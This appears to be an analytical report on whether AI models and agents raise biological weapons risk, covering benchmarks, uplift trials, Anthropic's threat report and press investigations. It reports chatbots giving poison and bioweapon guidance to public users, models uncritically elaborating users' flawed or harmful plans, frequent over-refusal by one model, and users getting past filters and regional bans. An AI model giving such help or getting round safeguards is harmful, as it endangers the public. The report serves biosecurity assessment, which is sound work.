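Someone using biological design tools has to know which tool suits the problem, format the data, write code, interpret the output and pass it to the next tool. An AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out a series of steps without constant direction, could do much of this for someone who only describes the goal.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that agents may increase both dangers Sandbrink described, by giving more people access to the tools and by helping experts design something worse. The forum also worries that agents could rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, which would make withholding the original less useful. Most of the brief describes what agents "may" or "could" do, so it isn't evidence that these dangers have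 arrived.

There is some evidence for the first steps. The forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. In a SecureBio test, agents use tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, to complete nine tasks from a protein-design project. GPT-5.5 did about as well as other leading models when it complied, but it refused so often that the results were hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at designing proteins and reproducing published AI tools.

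Anthropic compared its agents with people on a design problem that Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given to 57 Americans with strong skills in machine learning and biology. The participants received a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unexplained laboratory measurement. They had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score as high as possible. People had two to three hours, and the agents had two. Because the data were unpublished, the agents could not have memorized the answers.

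On prediction, Mythos 5.1's average score beat those of 90 percent of the people, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person's score. On design, its average beat the scores of at least three-quarters of them. Anthropic concluded that the model matched top performers in the American labor market. That conclusion seems fair for a two-hour problem with a clear score, but most design work takes longer and has no clear score.

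In a second test, models had to predict whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. The virus is harmless, and doctors use it to deliver gene therapy. Using only general knowledge and reasoning, Mythos 5.1 beat a simple use of ESM-2, a specialized AI model trained on proteins. So an LLM may sometimes not need the specialized tool. Anthropic had no human score for comparison.

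Longer sequences of steps have been harder for AI agents. The UK institute asked agents to design plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering. The agents learned to find the right pieces of DNA in online databases without being told which ones to look for. But up to October 2025 they struggled to complete the design, and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. Mythos 5.1 later scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. These were different tasks, so the scores do not show that agents can now complete a plasmid design.

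### Hands-on work and long projects

Low scores on a difficult test would be good evidence that a model is not dangerous. High scores are much harder to interpret, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They consider VCT the most informative of the common public tests. By contrast, part of LAB-Bench tests whether models can find errors that the test writers inserted into published protocols, even though a real attacker could just download the correct version.

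Even VCT cannot test physical tacit knowledge. A written test also does not show whether a person could get into a well-equipped laboratory, or build one without attracting attention. Ho and Berg think skeptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, but they agree that only physical experiments can settle the question.

Benchmark questions are also short, while a research project can take months. In Anthropic's open-ended exercises with experts, Mythos 5.1 was good at reviewing the literature and combining published ideas. But it rarely proposed anything the reviewers considered new, and it often returned to the same design however they phrased the request. It also underestimated how errors would build up over a long project. Earlier models often invented citations. Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but it sometimes misstated what a real paper had found, and only a reader who knew the field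 was likely to notice.

SecureBio's experts were more impressed by GPT-5.5. Three biologists spent about 22 hours questioning it, and in one case it proposed a series of experiments that closely resembled a real, unpublished study. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's findings, because a competent scientist can often work out the sensible next experiment from what is already known, which is a different skill from having an original idea.

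Experts can also disagree widely. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate how much help Mythos 5.1 gave, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. A third expert rated it zero, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or simple web search.

### Poor questions and wrong answer keys

A benchmark supplies a clear question with the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details are relevant. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to accept the user's framing of a problem, so poorly framed questions led to poor answers. It also offered optimistic plans, which it readily corrected when users knew enough to object, but other users missed the errors and carried them forward.

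The UK institute has tried to make its questions more realistic by imitating how a beginner would ask for help, using photographs of typical problems such as contamination or a puzzling instrument reading. In mid-2025, models outscored experts on these questions for the first time. That partly answers the objection about poor questions, but a beginner still has to notice that something is wrong and take a useful photograph.

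Finally, the tests can contain errors. *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026) summarizes a June essay by an anonymous biologist who found "comically sloppy" errors in BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems published by Anthropic. One question about human biology had an answer based on mouse data. Others misidentified contamination or misclassified organisms, and some had more than one defensible answer, depending on a laboratory's conventions. The biologist argued that such mistakes should make people doubt Anthropic's warnings about biological risk, and that slow experiments, not a shortage of thinking, hold biology back.

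The errors in BioMysteryBench are a good reason to distrust its scores but a weaker reason to dismiss the warnings, because Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of Mythos 5.1 did not include that benchmark. A wrong answer key also usually makes a model look worse than it is, by marking correct answers as mistakes. Justen suspected such errors when scores on several older benchmarks leveled off well below 100 percent.

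Flawed grading can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In another test Anthropic used, models try to design pieces of viral DNA that would pass the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic warned that the automatic grading may accept designs that would not produce a working virus and reject others that might. The company plans to stop reporting the test.

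## Trials of whether AI helps people do hazardous biology

AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions much more accurately, but nobody has yet shown that it helps them finish a demanding laboratory project. In the largest laboratory trial, people with AI models from mid-2025 did no better overall than people with only the internet. A later analysis traced many failures to wrong advice from the models, and newer models no longer make some of those mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial of the newer models.

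### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus an LLM, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more capable or more motivated. Ideally, the scorers do not know who had AI. Volunteers know which group they are in, so those without AI may get discouraged.

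Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people with AI succeeded twice as often.

Volunteers in these trials write a plan, answer questions, or practice on something harmless. Plans are the cheapest to study.

### Early trials of planning

The first trials found little evidence that AI helped. In 2024, RAND compared biological attack plans from 36 experts, students and novices, some of whom could use one of two LLMs. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

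OpenAI's 2024 trial, the source of Walsh's data, avoided that problem by using a research version of its model with fewer safeguards. The model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the 50 experts and by 0.25 points for the 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Other developers were slow to follow. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies and listed trials only for Anthropic. In Anthropic's trials, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Claude's help in these trials was one reason Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules.

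### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They gave problems from eight tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

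The ratio is high partly because the novices did so badly without AI. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts their accuracy at about 5 percent without LLMs and still only 17 percent with them. (Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks or people.) Many of the questions used the all-or-nothing scoring of the Virology Capabilities Test. Someone who randomly guesses whether each of five statements is true will get them all right about 3 percent of the time, so the novices without AI may have done little better than guessing.

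Novices with LLMs outscored experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so more time might have narrowed the gap.

Novices using LLMs often scored lower than the LLMs did alone. The researchers concluded that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could. They may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers they did not understand.

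The design has some weaknesses. Only the 47 participants with programming experience, who did the longer computing tasks, were randomly assigned to groups. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did all the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. This prevents differences in ability between two groups from distorting the result, but ten people is a small sample. A few participants also found questions from two of the tests online.

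The effect probably looked smaller than it was because the researchers gave every novice the scientific paper on which a long virology task was based, so those without AI did not have to find it.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods, though half were studying or had studied a biological science.

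The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The models available at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was added in the last few weeks of the trial. Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

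The researchers wanted to imitate the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence without letting anyone make a dangerous one, so they divided it into separate tasks that used harmless materials and did not fit together into a real project. Participants first practiced measuring small amounts of liquid. They then had to complete three core tasks: keep cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA.

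Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

To keep the scoring blind, participants submitted samples under code names, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples before staff tested them. The researchers had registered the main comparison in advance, so they could not pick a more favorable one later. They lowered the passing mark for producing the virus because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark, but they made this change before learning who was in which group.

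Very few people finished. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks, or 5.2 percent, compared with five of the 76 without them, or 6.6 percent. The risk ratio is therefore:

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.052 ÷ 0.066 = 0.79

Taken literally, this means LLMs made people 21 percent less likely to succeed, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6 percent, the true rate with LLMs could be as low as 1.6 percent or as high as 17 percent. LLMs could have seriously hindered people, perhaps by sending them in the wrong direction, or more than doubled their success rate.

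The interval is so wide because it depends on only nine successes. One extra success in the LLM group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially.

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists, who also predicted far more successes than occurred, 12 percent without LLMs and 27 percent with them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if LLMs doubled the odds of success.

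### Signs of a modest benefit

The success rate was higher with LLMs on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. If LLMs had no effect, a difference at least this large in their favor would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. People with LLMs also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But the researchers compared several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

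Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for each task's difficulty and each participant's skill. They estimated that LLMs make a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the chance that LLMs help at all at 85.5 percent.

The upper limit of 2.62 matches the main result's by coincidence, since one interval is for a single typical task and the other is for completing all three core tasks. The pooled estimate makes better use of the data, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance, because the researchers chose this method only after the trial had produced so few successes.

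People with LLMs also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step in assembling DNA. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time, but the researchers did not test this.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

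The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that the models didn't help because the novices did not know how to use them well. About 40 percent of the LLM group, for example, never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images. But in the cell-growing task, people who used LLMs more or uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed. This suggests that using the models more would not have been enough, though using them more skillfully might have been.

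The trial was also easier than a real project because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid attention or connect the steps. Even the nine who succeeded did not show that they could complete such a project alone. But the trial was harder in other ways, since participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, and a determined person could work for longer than eight weeks.

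### Wrong advice from the models

The trial seemed to support the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier for novices. In the DNA-assembly task, 60 people in the LLM group requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 succeeded. It looked as if most had a good plan but lacked the manual skill to carry it out.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenged this explanation. They and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the LLMs and their laboratory notebooks. Many people whom the original analysis had counted as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The team therefore looked at what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

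| Stage of the DNA-assembly task | People in the LLM group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 12 (20 percent) succeeded at the manual work. But 31 of the 60 were following a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Among the 29 with a workable plan, the success rate was 41 percent.

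Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had the wrong plan and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. The LLMs often gave incorrect advice about choosing the right pieces of DNA, a task that requires no manual skill and for which the researchers had expected them to be especially useful.

Rodriguez and colleagues caution that nobody can know whether the people with the wrong plan would have succeeded with the right one, because they might still have made a mistake in the laboratory. The 41 percent figure could also be too high for novices in general, because people who got the plan right may have been more careful at everything else.

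The reanalysis covers only the LLM group, so it does not show that LLMs gave worse advice than people could find online. Hong and colleagues found that people with LLMs requested materials sooner than people without them, but both groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. The LLMs seem to have given people the confidence to start earlier.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. The team therefore thinks a new trial could find more uplift. In the best case, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, and more than half would still have failed.

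This finding supports SecureBio's argument, made a month earlier, that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The table suggests that neither side is entirely right. Wrong plans account for more of the failures than poor laboratory work does, but 17 people failed with a workable plan, so better advice would not have been enough for everyone.

Two smaller trials in 2025 also point to false advice as a problem. In one, Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten novices try to make bacteria produce a precursor of human insulin, some with an LLM and some without. The LLM users seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference was not significant, and incorrect answers delayed some of them. A trial this small can detect only a very large effect. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant.

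In the other trial, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. Those with LLMs did slightly worse than those without, partly because hallucinations misled them. The difference could also be due to chance.

These trials are the most direct evidence that unreliable answers have limited what people can do with AI in biology.

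### Trials with trained biologists

Companies have also tested whether AI helps people who already have scientific training. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, in the system cards for its models. These trials involved planning but no laboratory work.

In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defense to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours to work. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

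| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six who had only the internet. But none wrote a complete one, and even the best contained two critical failures. The model did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. In the computer tests, LLMs alone had also often matched or beaten the novices who used them.

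Differences between the models are less certain. The groups were small, and participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days rather than three to use their 16 hours. This may be why people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5.

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. Even at 1.8, most protocols would probably fail. For example, if a protocol has a 10 percent chance of containing each of 18 independent errors, it will contain 1.8 on average and has only about a 15 percent chance of avoiding them all. Anthropic also stresses that a perfect protocol would still be difficult to carry out, even for experts.

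In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The outside graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases the model elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that worked without AI, so the exercise does not measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.

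For the next model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave a similar assignment to five three-person teams that it describes as non-expert. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the plan, and the least on obtaining and producing the agent. Every plan still had critical gaps. The teams' self-reports are weak evidence, because people who cannot recognize a model's mistakes may overestimate how much it helped them.

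Anthropic says that in chemistry, non-experts with Mythos 5 did significantly better than a group with only the internet, but it gives no figures. The resulting plans looked plausible on paper but relied on untested assumptions about the physics and producing larger amounts, which the model could not resolve.

The strongest sign of uplift came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with a specialist in using LLMs and asked each pair to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, including two of the world's leading ones, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease expert on both scientific quality and feasibility.

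Graders estimated that the work the teams finished in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI to test this. Six teams are also too few to support Anthropic's suggestion that Mythos 5 erased the specialists' advantage. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would take both of the top two places one time in five by chance. It is still striking that the world's leading specialists did not come out ahead.

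Skilled help with using the model may explain part of this result. The novices in Active Site's trial had only a four-hour course, while each of these biologists partnered with an LLM specialist. Other trials may therefore understate what a well-organized team could do.

Anthropic's list of tests for Mythos 5 does not include the virus-protocol trial, so readers cannot tell whether its average would be lower than Mythos Preview's 4.3 critical failures. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But it notes that this conclusion depends heavily on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it.

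### People and models that trials have not covered

The biggest gap is in laboratory trials of trained people. Planning trials have included biologists with PhDs, but there seems to be no published trial of whether LLMs help experts, or even people with a year or two of experience, succeed at physical lab work. This matters because even modest help for experts could add a lot of risk.

No published laboratory trial of comparable size has used models released since the summer of 2025. Amodei's forecast was about the models of 2025 and 2026, so the best evidence about laboratory work covers only the beginning of that period. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's newer tests, including one that measures how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 can carry out in a simulation. Such a test can reveal better planning, but not whether a person could follow the plan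 with real equipment.

Active Site's participants could not use models from other companies, such as the leading Chinese open-weight models. The trial also did not test LLMs built into specialized biology software, or systems that direct laboratory robots.

Speed is a bigger obstacle to filling these gaps than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that a major biology benchmark costs about as much and that companies could share the cost. It also thinks researchers could now run such trials faster without losing rigor. But the results of Active Site's trial came out in February 2026, six months after it ended, and the evidence about wrong advice came out in November, when the models that had given the advice were more than a year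 old.

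## Misuse observed in real AI systems

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a biological attack carried out with the help of AI. The closest cases are ambiguous. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, but it did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Police and prosecutors have also linked chatbots to two bombings in the United States and an alleged poison plot in India. There is no good public evidence that AI gave anyone in these cases an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

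### Anthropic's five biology cases

The five cases come from the threat report of September 10, 2026, that also described influence operations. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons. All five involved working scientists who used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries.

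| Research | What Claude contributed | What Anthropic's automatic filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more harmful | Nothing on the original grant application, but later some editing of research documents | Blocked the application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help with planning studies, analyzing data and writing | Kept the work off the stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones |
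| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A complete draft of a grant application, in about an hour | Allowed it |
| Animal venoms as a source of painkillers and other drugs | Help with a collection of venom molecules and software to improve them | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins, mainly for stated medical purposes | Help with computer design and progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

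Anthropic says it banned the accounts in all five cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case it also informed governments and other AI companies, but the people running the accounts returned within days. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users because of their location, not their research. The filter let most of the work in the last three cases go ahead, so headlines that said Anthropic had "blocked" these efforts were only partly right.

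The first two cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Chikungunya, which mosquitoes spread, causes fever and joint pain that can last for months. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. They could also turn to another company's model when Claude refused. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. Claude's refusals therefore don't show how much help the group got from AI overall.

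Bird flu has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but it does not yet spread efficiently between people. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about an early-stage project, and the data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and "primarily clerical", but its description of that help includes devising and designing studies, which many scientists would not call clerical. A better reason to think the help was limited is that, according to Anthropic, the two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, cannot do expert-level biology.

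None of the biology cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, but the smallpox-related application came from Claude Opus 5, which did almost as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. It clearly saved time, but a scientist with access to a high-containment laboratory could presumably have written an application without it.

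These users were trained scientists, and no published laboratory trial seems to have tested how much AI helps such people. Anthropic says Claude's contributions to dual-use work ranged from organizing documents to accelerating research, but it did not measure how much faster anyone worked.

### Why intent is hard to read

Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Nobody could determine their intent from the research alone. A scientist who learns which gene helps a virus evade the immune system can remove that gene to weaken the virus, perhaps for a vaccine. Someone else could use the same finding to preserve that ability or transfer it to another virus. Similarly, several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it, as Botox, to treat migraines.

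Even the scientists may not know what their work is for, a problem Anthropic compares to Biopreparat, a Soviet program that secretly developed biological weapons. Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

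This history shows that an innocent-looking project may belong to a weapons program, but it is not evidence that any particular project does. It also makes suspicion very hard to dispel, because if a scientist's sincere belief in a medical purpose does not count in a project's favor, almost nothing in the conversations with Claude could clear that project.

Secrecy is also a poor clue to whether someone is working on weapons, because anyone who uses Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it has to hide their location, even to work on vaccines. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that such concealment can be a sign of a weapons program but could also come from scientists who want the best tools for their careers.

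Concealment is better evidence of a user's intent when it goes beyond what they need to get access. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. This is more suspicious than hiding a location, although a scientist might also do it to protect unpublished results.

Intent was much clearer in some of the conventional-weapons cases in the same report. A group in Yemen, for example, made requests that no medical purpose could explain. It used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software, then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

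### What specialists made of the cases

In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official for biological defense, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". He was concerned because a military institution was involved.

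Koblentz was more skeptical. He noted that all the pathogens in the report already cause disease in parts of the world, so there are ordinary reasons to study them. He added that the American military also funds research on infections that threaten its troops. He said it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons program. Before judging, he would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them, what their institutions were connected to, and whether there was other evidence of a weapons program in the country. A chatbot's records would contain little of this, and Anthropic withheld the names outsiders would need to look it up.

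Anthropic drew a narrower conclusion than Weber, taking the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats", but of significant dual-use research by people connected with worrying governments, who regularly get around its restrictions. The cases support this reasonably well, if Anthropic has described them accurately. Like the influence operations, they were hand-picked and may not be representative, but Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic did not say how many of the rest were worrying.

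Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account for much of this because the company published neither the conversations nor an independent check of them. Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did review the report before its release.

The company also stands to benefit from its report, which recommends offering the most powerful biological capabilities only to verified users. Such a rule would favor companies that can check who their users are over developers of open-weight models. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) noted in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the report appeared in a week when warnings that AI could destroy humanity were already in the news. Months earlier, the pseudonymous critic Cremieux had argued in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that people should ignore the company's calls for special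 regulation of biology because it did not understand the field.

Anthropic's interest in the story does not prove it false. The company also admitted unflattering facts, including that banned users quickly returned and that its filter let most of the toxin work through. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for catching the cases and publishing them. He was more troubled that this was voluntary, since no US policy requires companies to test their models for such dangers.

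Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that specialized tools already let moderately skilled people change an existing virus in dangerous ways. But he says the tools cannot invent a wholly new virus, and people still need essential supplies to make anything. On this view, the five cases are a reason to prepare for modified versions of known diseases.

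### Answers that chatbots gave to scientists

*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, April 2026) reported on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed making or using biological weapons. Scientists who test models for AI companies shared the conversations with the newspaper. Some of the answers came from publicly available models.

One of the testers, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had examined an unreleased model. Its answers included ideas he had not thought to ask about, and he was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Relman did not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

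Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran one of the small uplift trials, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI and wants companies to restrict more biological information. A Google product gave another scientist a long set of instructions. He found errors in them but thought they could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

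The New York Times showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins found some of the suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the practical planning advice could help skilled biologists, because experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Most AI tests leave out the weaponization stage. Researchers understand that stage less well than the laboratory work, Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

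Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its experts had found that the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations was public and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. OpenAI said one of the ChatGPT examples did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said that plausible text is very different from what a person would need to act on it.

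Researchers writing for GNET, a network that studies extremism and technology, examined a chatbot's answers about viruses and reached a conclusion between these positions. They found that the answers agreed with the published science and, though not complete instructions, were accurate enough to help someone with training and a suitable laboratory.

The investigation shows that some public models would discuss these subjects, at least with experts who knew what to ask. It does not show uplift, because nobody compared the answers with what the same people could have found using a search engine. It also cannot show how often models refuse, because scientists who wanted to warn the public chose which conversations to share. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a conflict of interest.

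Amodei relied on much the same kind of evidence in 2023, but several of these models were finished products with their safeguards on. The companies' best defense is therefore that the answers were not useful enough to cause harm. Readers cannot check this because the newspaper understandably withheld the most dangerous details.

### What ordinary users asked ChatGPT

In a second investigation, the Wall Street Journal reported on July 25, 2026, that hundreds of members of the public around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The questions began in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reported that some people received step-by-step guides that OpenAI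 employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It had rated GPT-5 as high-risk for biology that summer but lowered the rating in the fall.

This is some of the only evidence about how many people might want such help, which is the third premise in the argument behind Amodei's forecast. But some of these people may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot rather than planning an attack. Hundreds of people are also a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, although the premise does not require many.

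The employees' judgment about high school students also deserves some caution, because Active Site's trial found that novices often failed at laboratory tasks even with a workable plan. But making a simple poison may be much easier than making a virus, so the trial is not a good guide to every request.

A person whose account an AI company has flagged and banned can still go on to kill. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar but did not alert the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian police say Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge the following February. The attack had nothing to do with biology, and the ban does not show that ChatGPT helped.

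### Two bombings and an alleged poison plot

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the fireworks packed inside it exploded. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone anonymously. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this use of AI a "game changer" and said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given only publicly available information and had warned against illegal activity (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*).

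ChatGPT may have saved Livelsberger some time, but it probably did not make the attack possible. He had military training, and he could have found fireworks for sale without AI. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune (2025), and the sheriff thought he had probably planned something worse.

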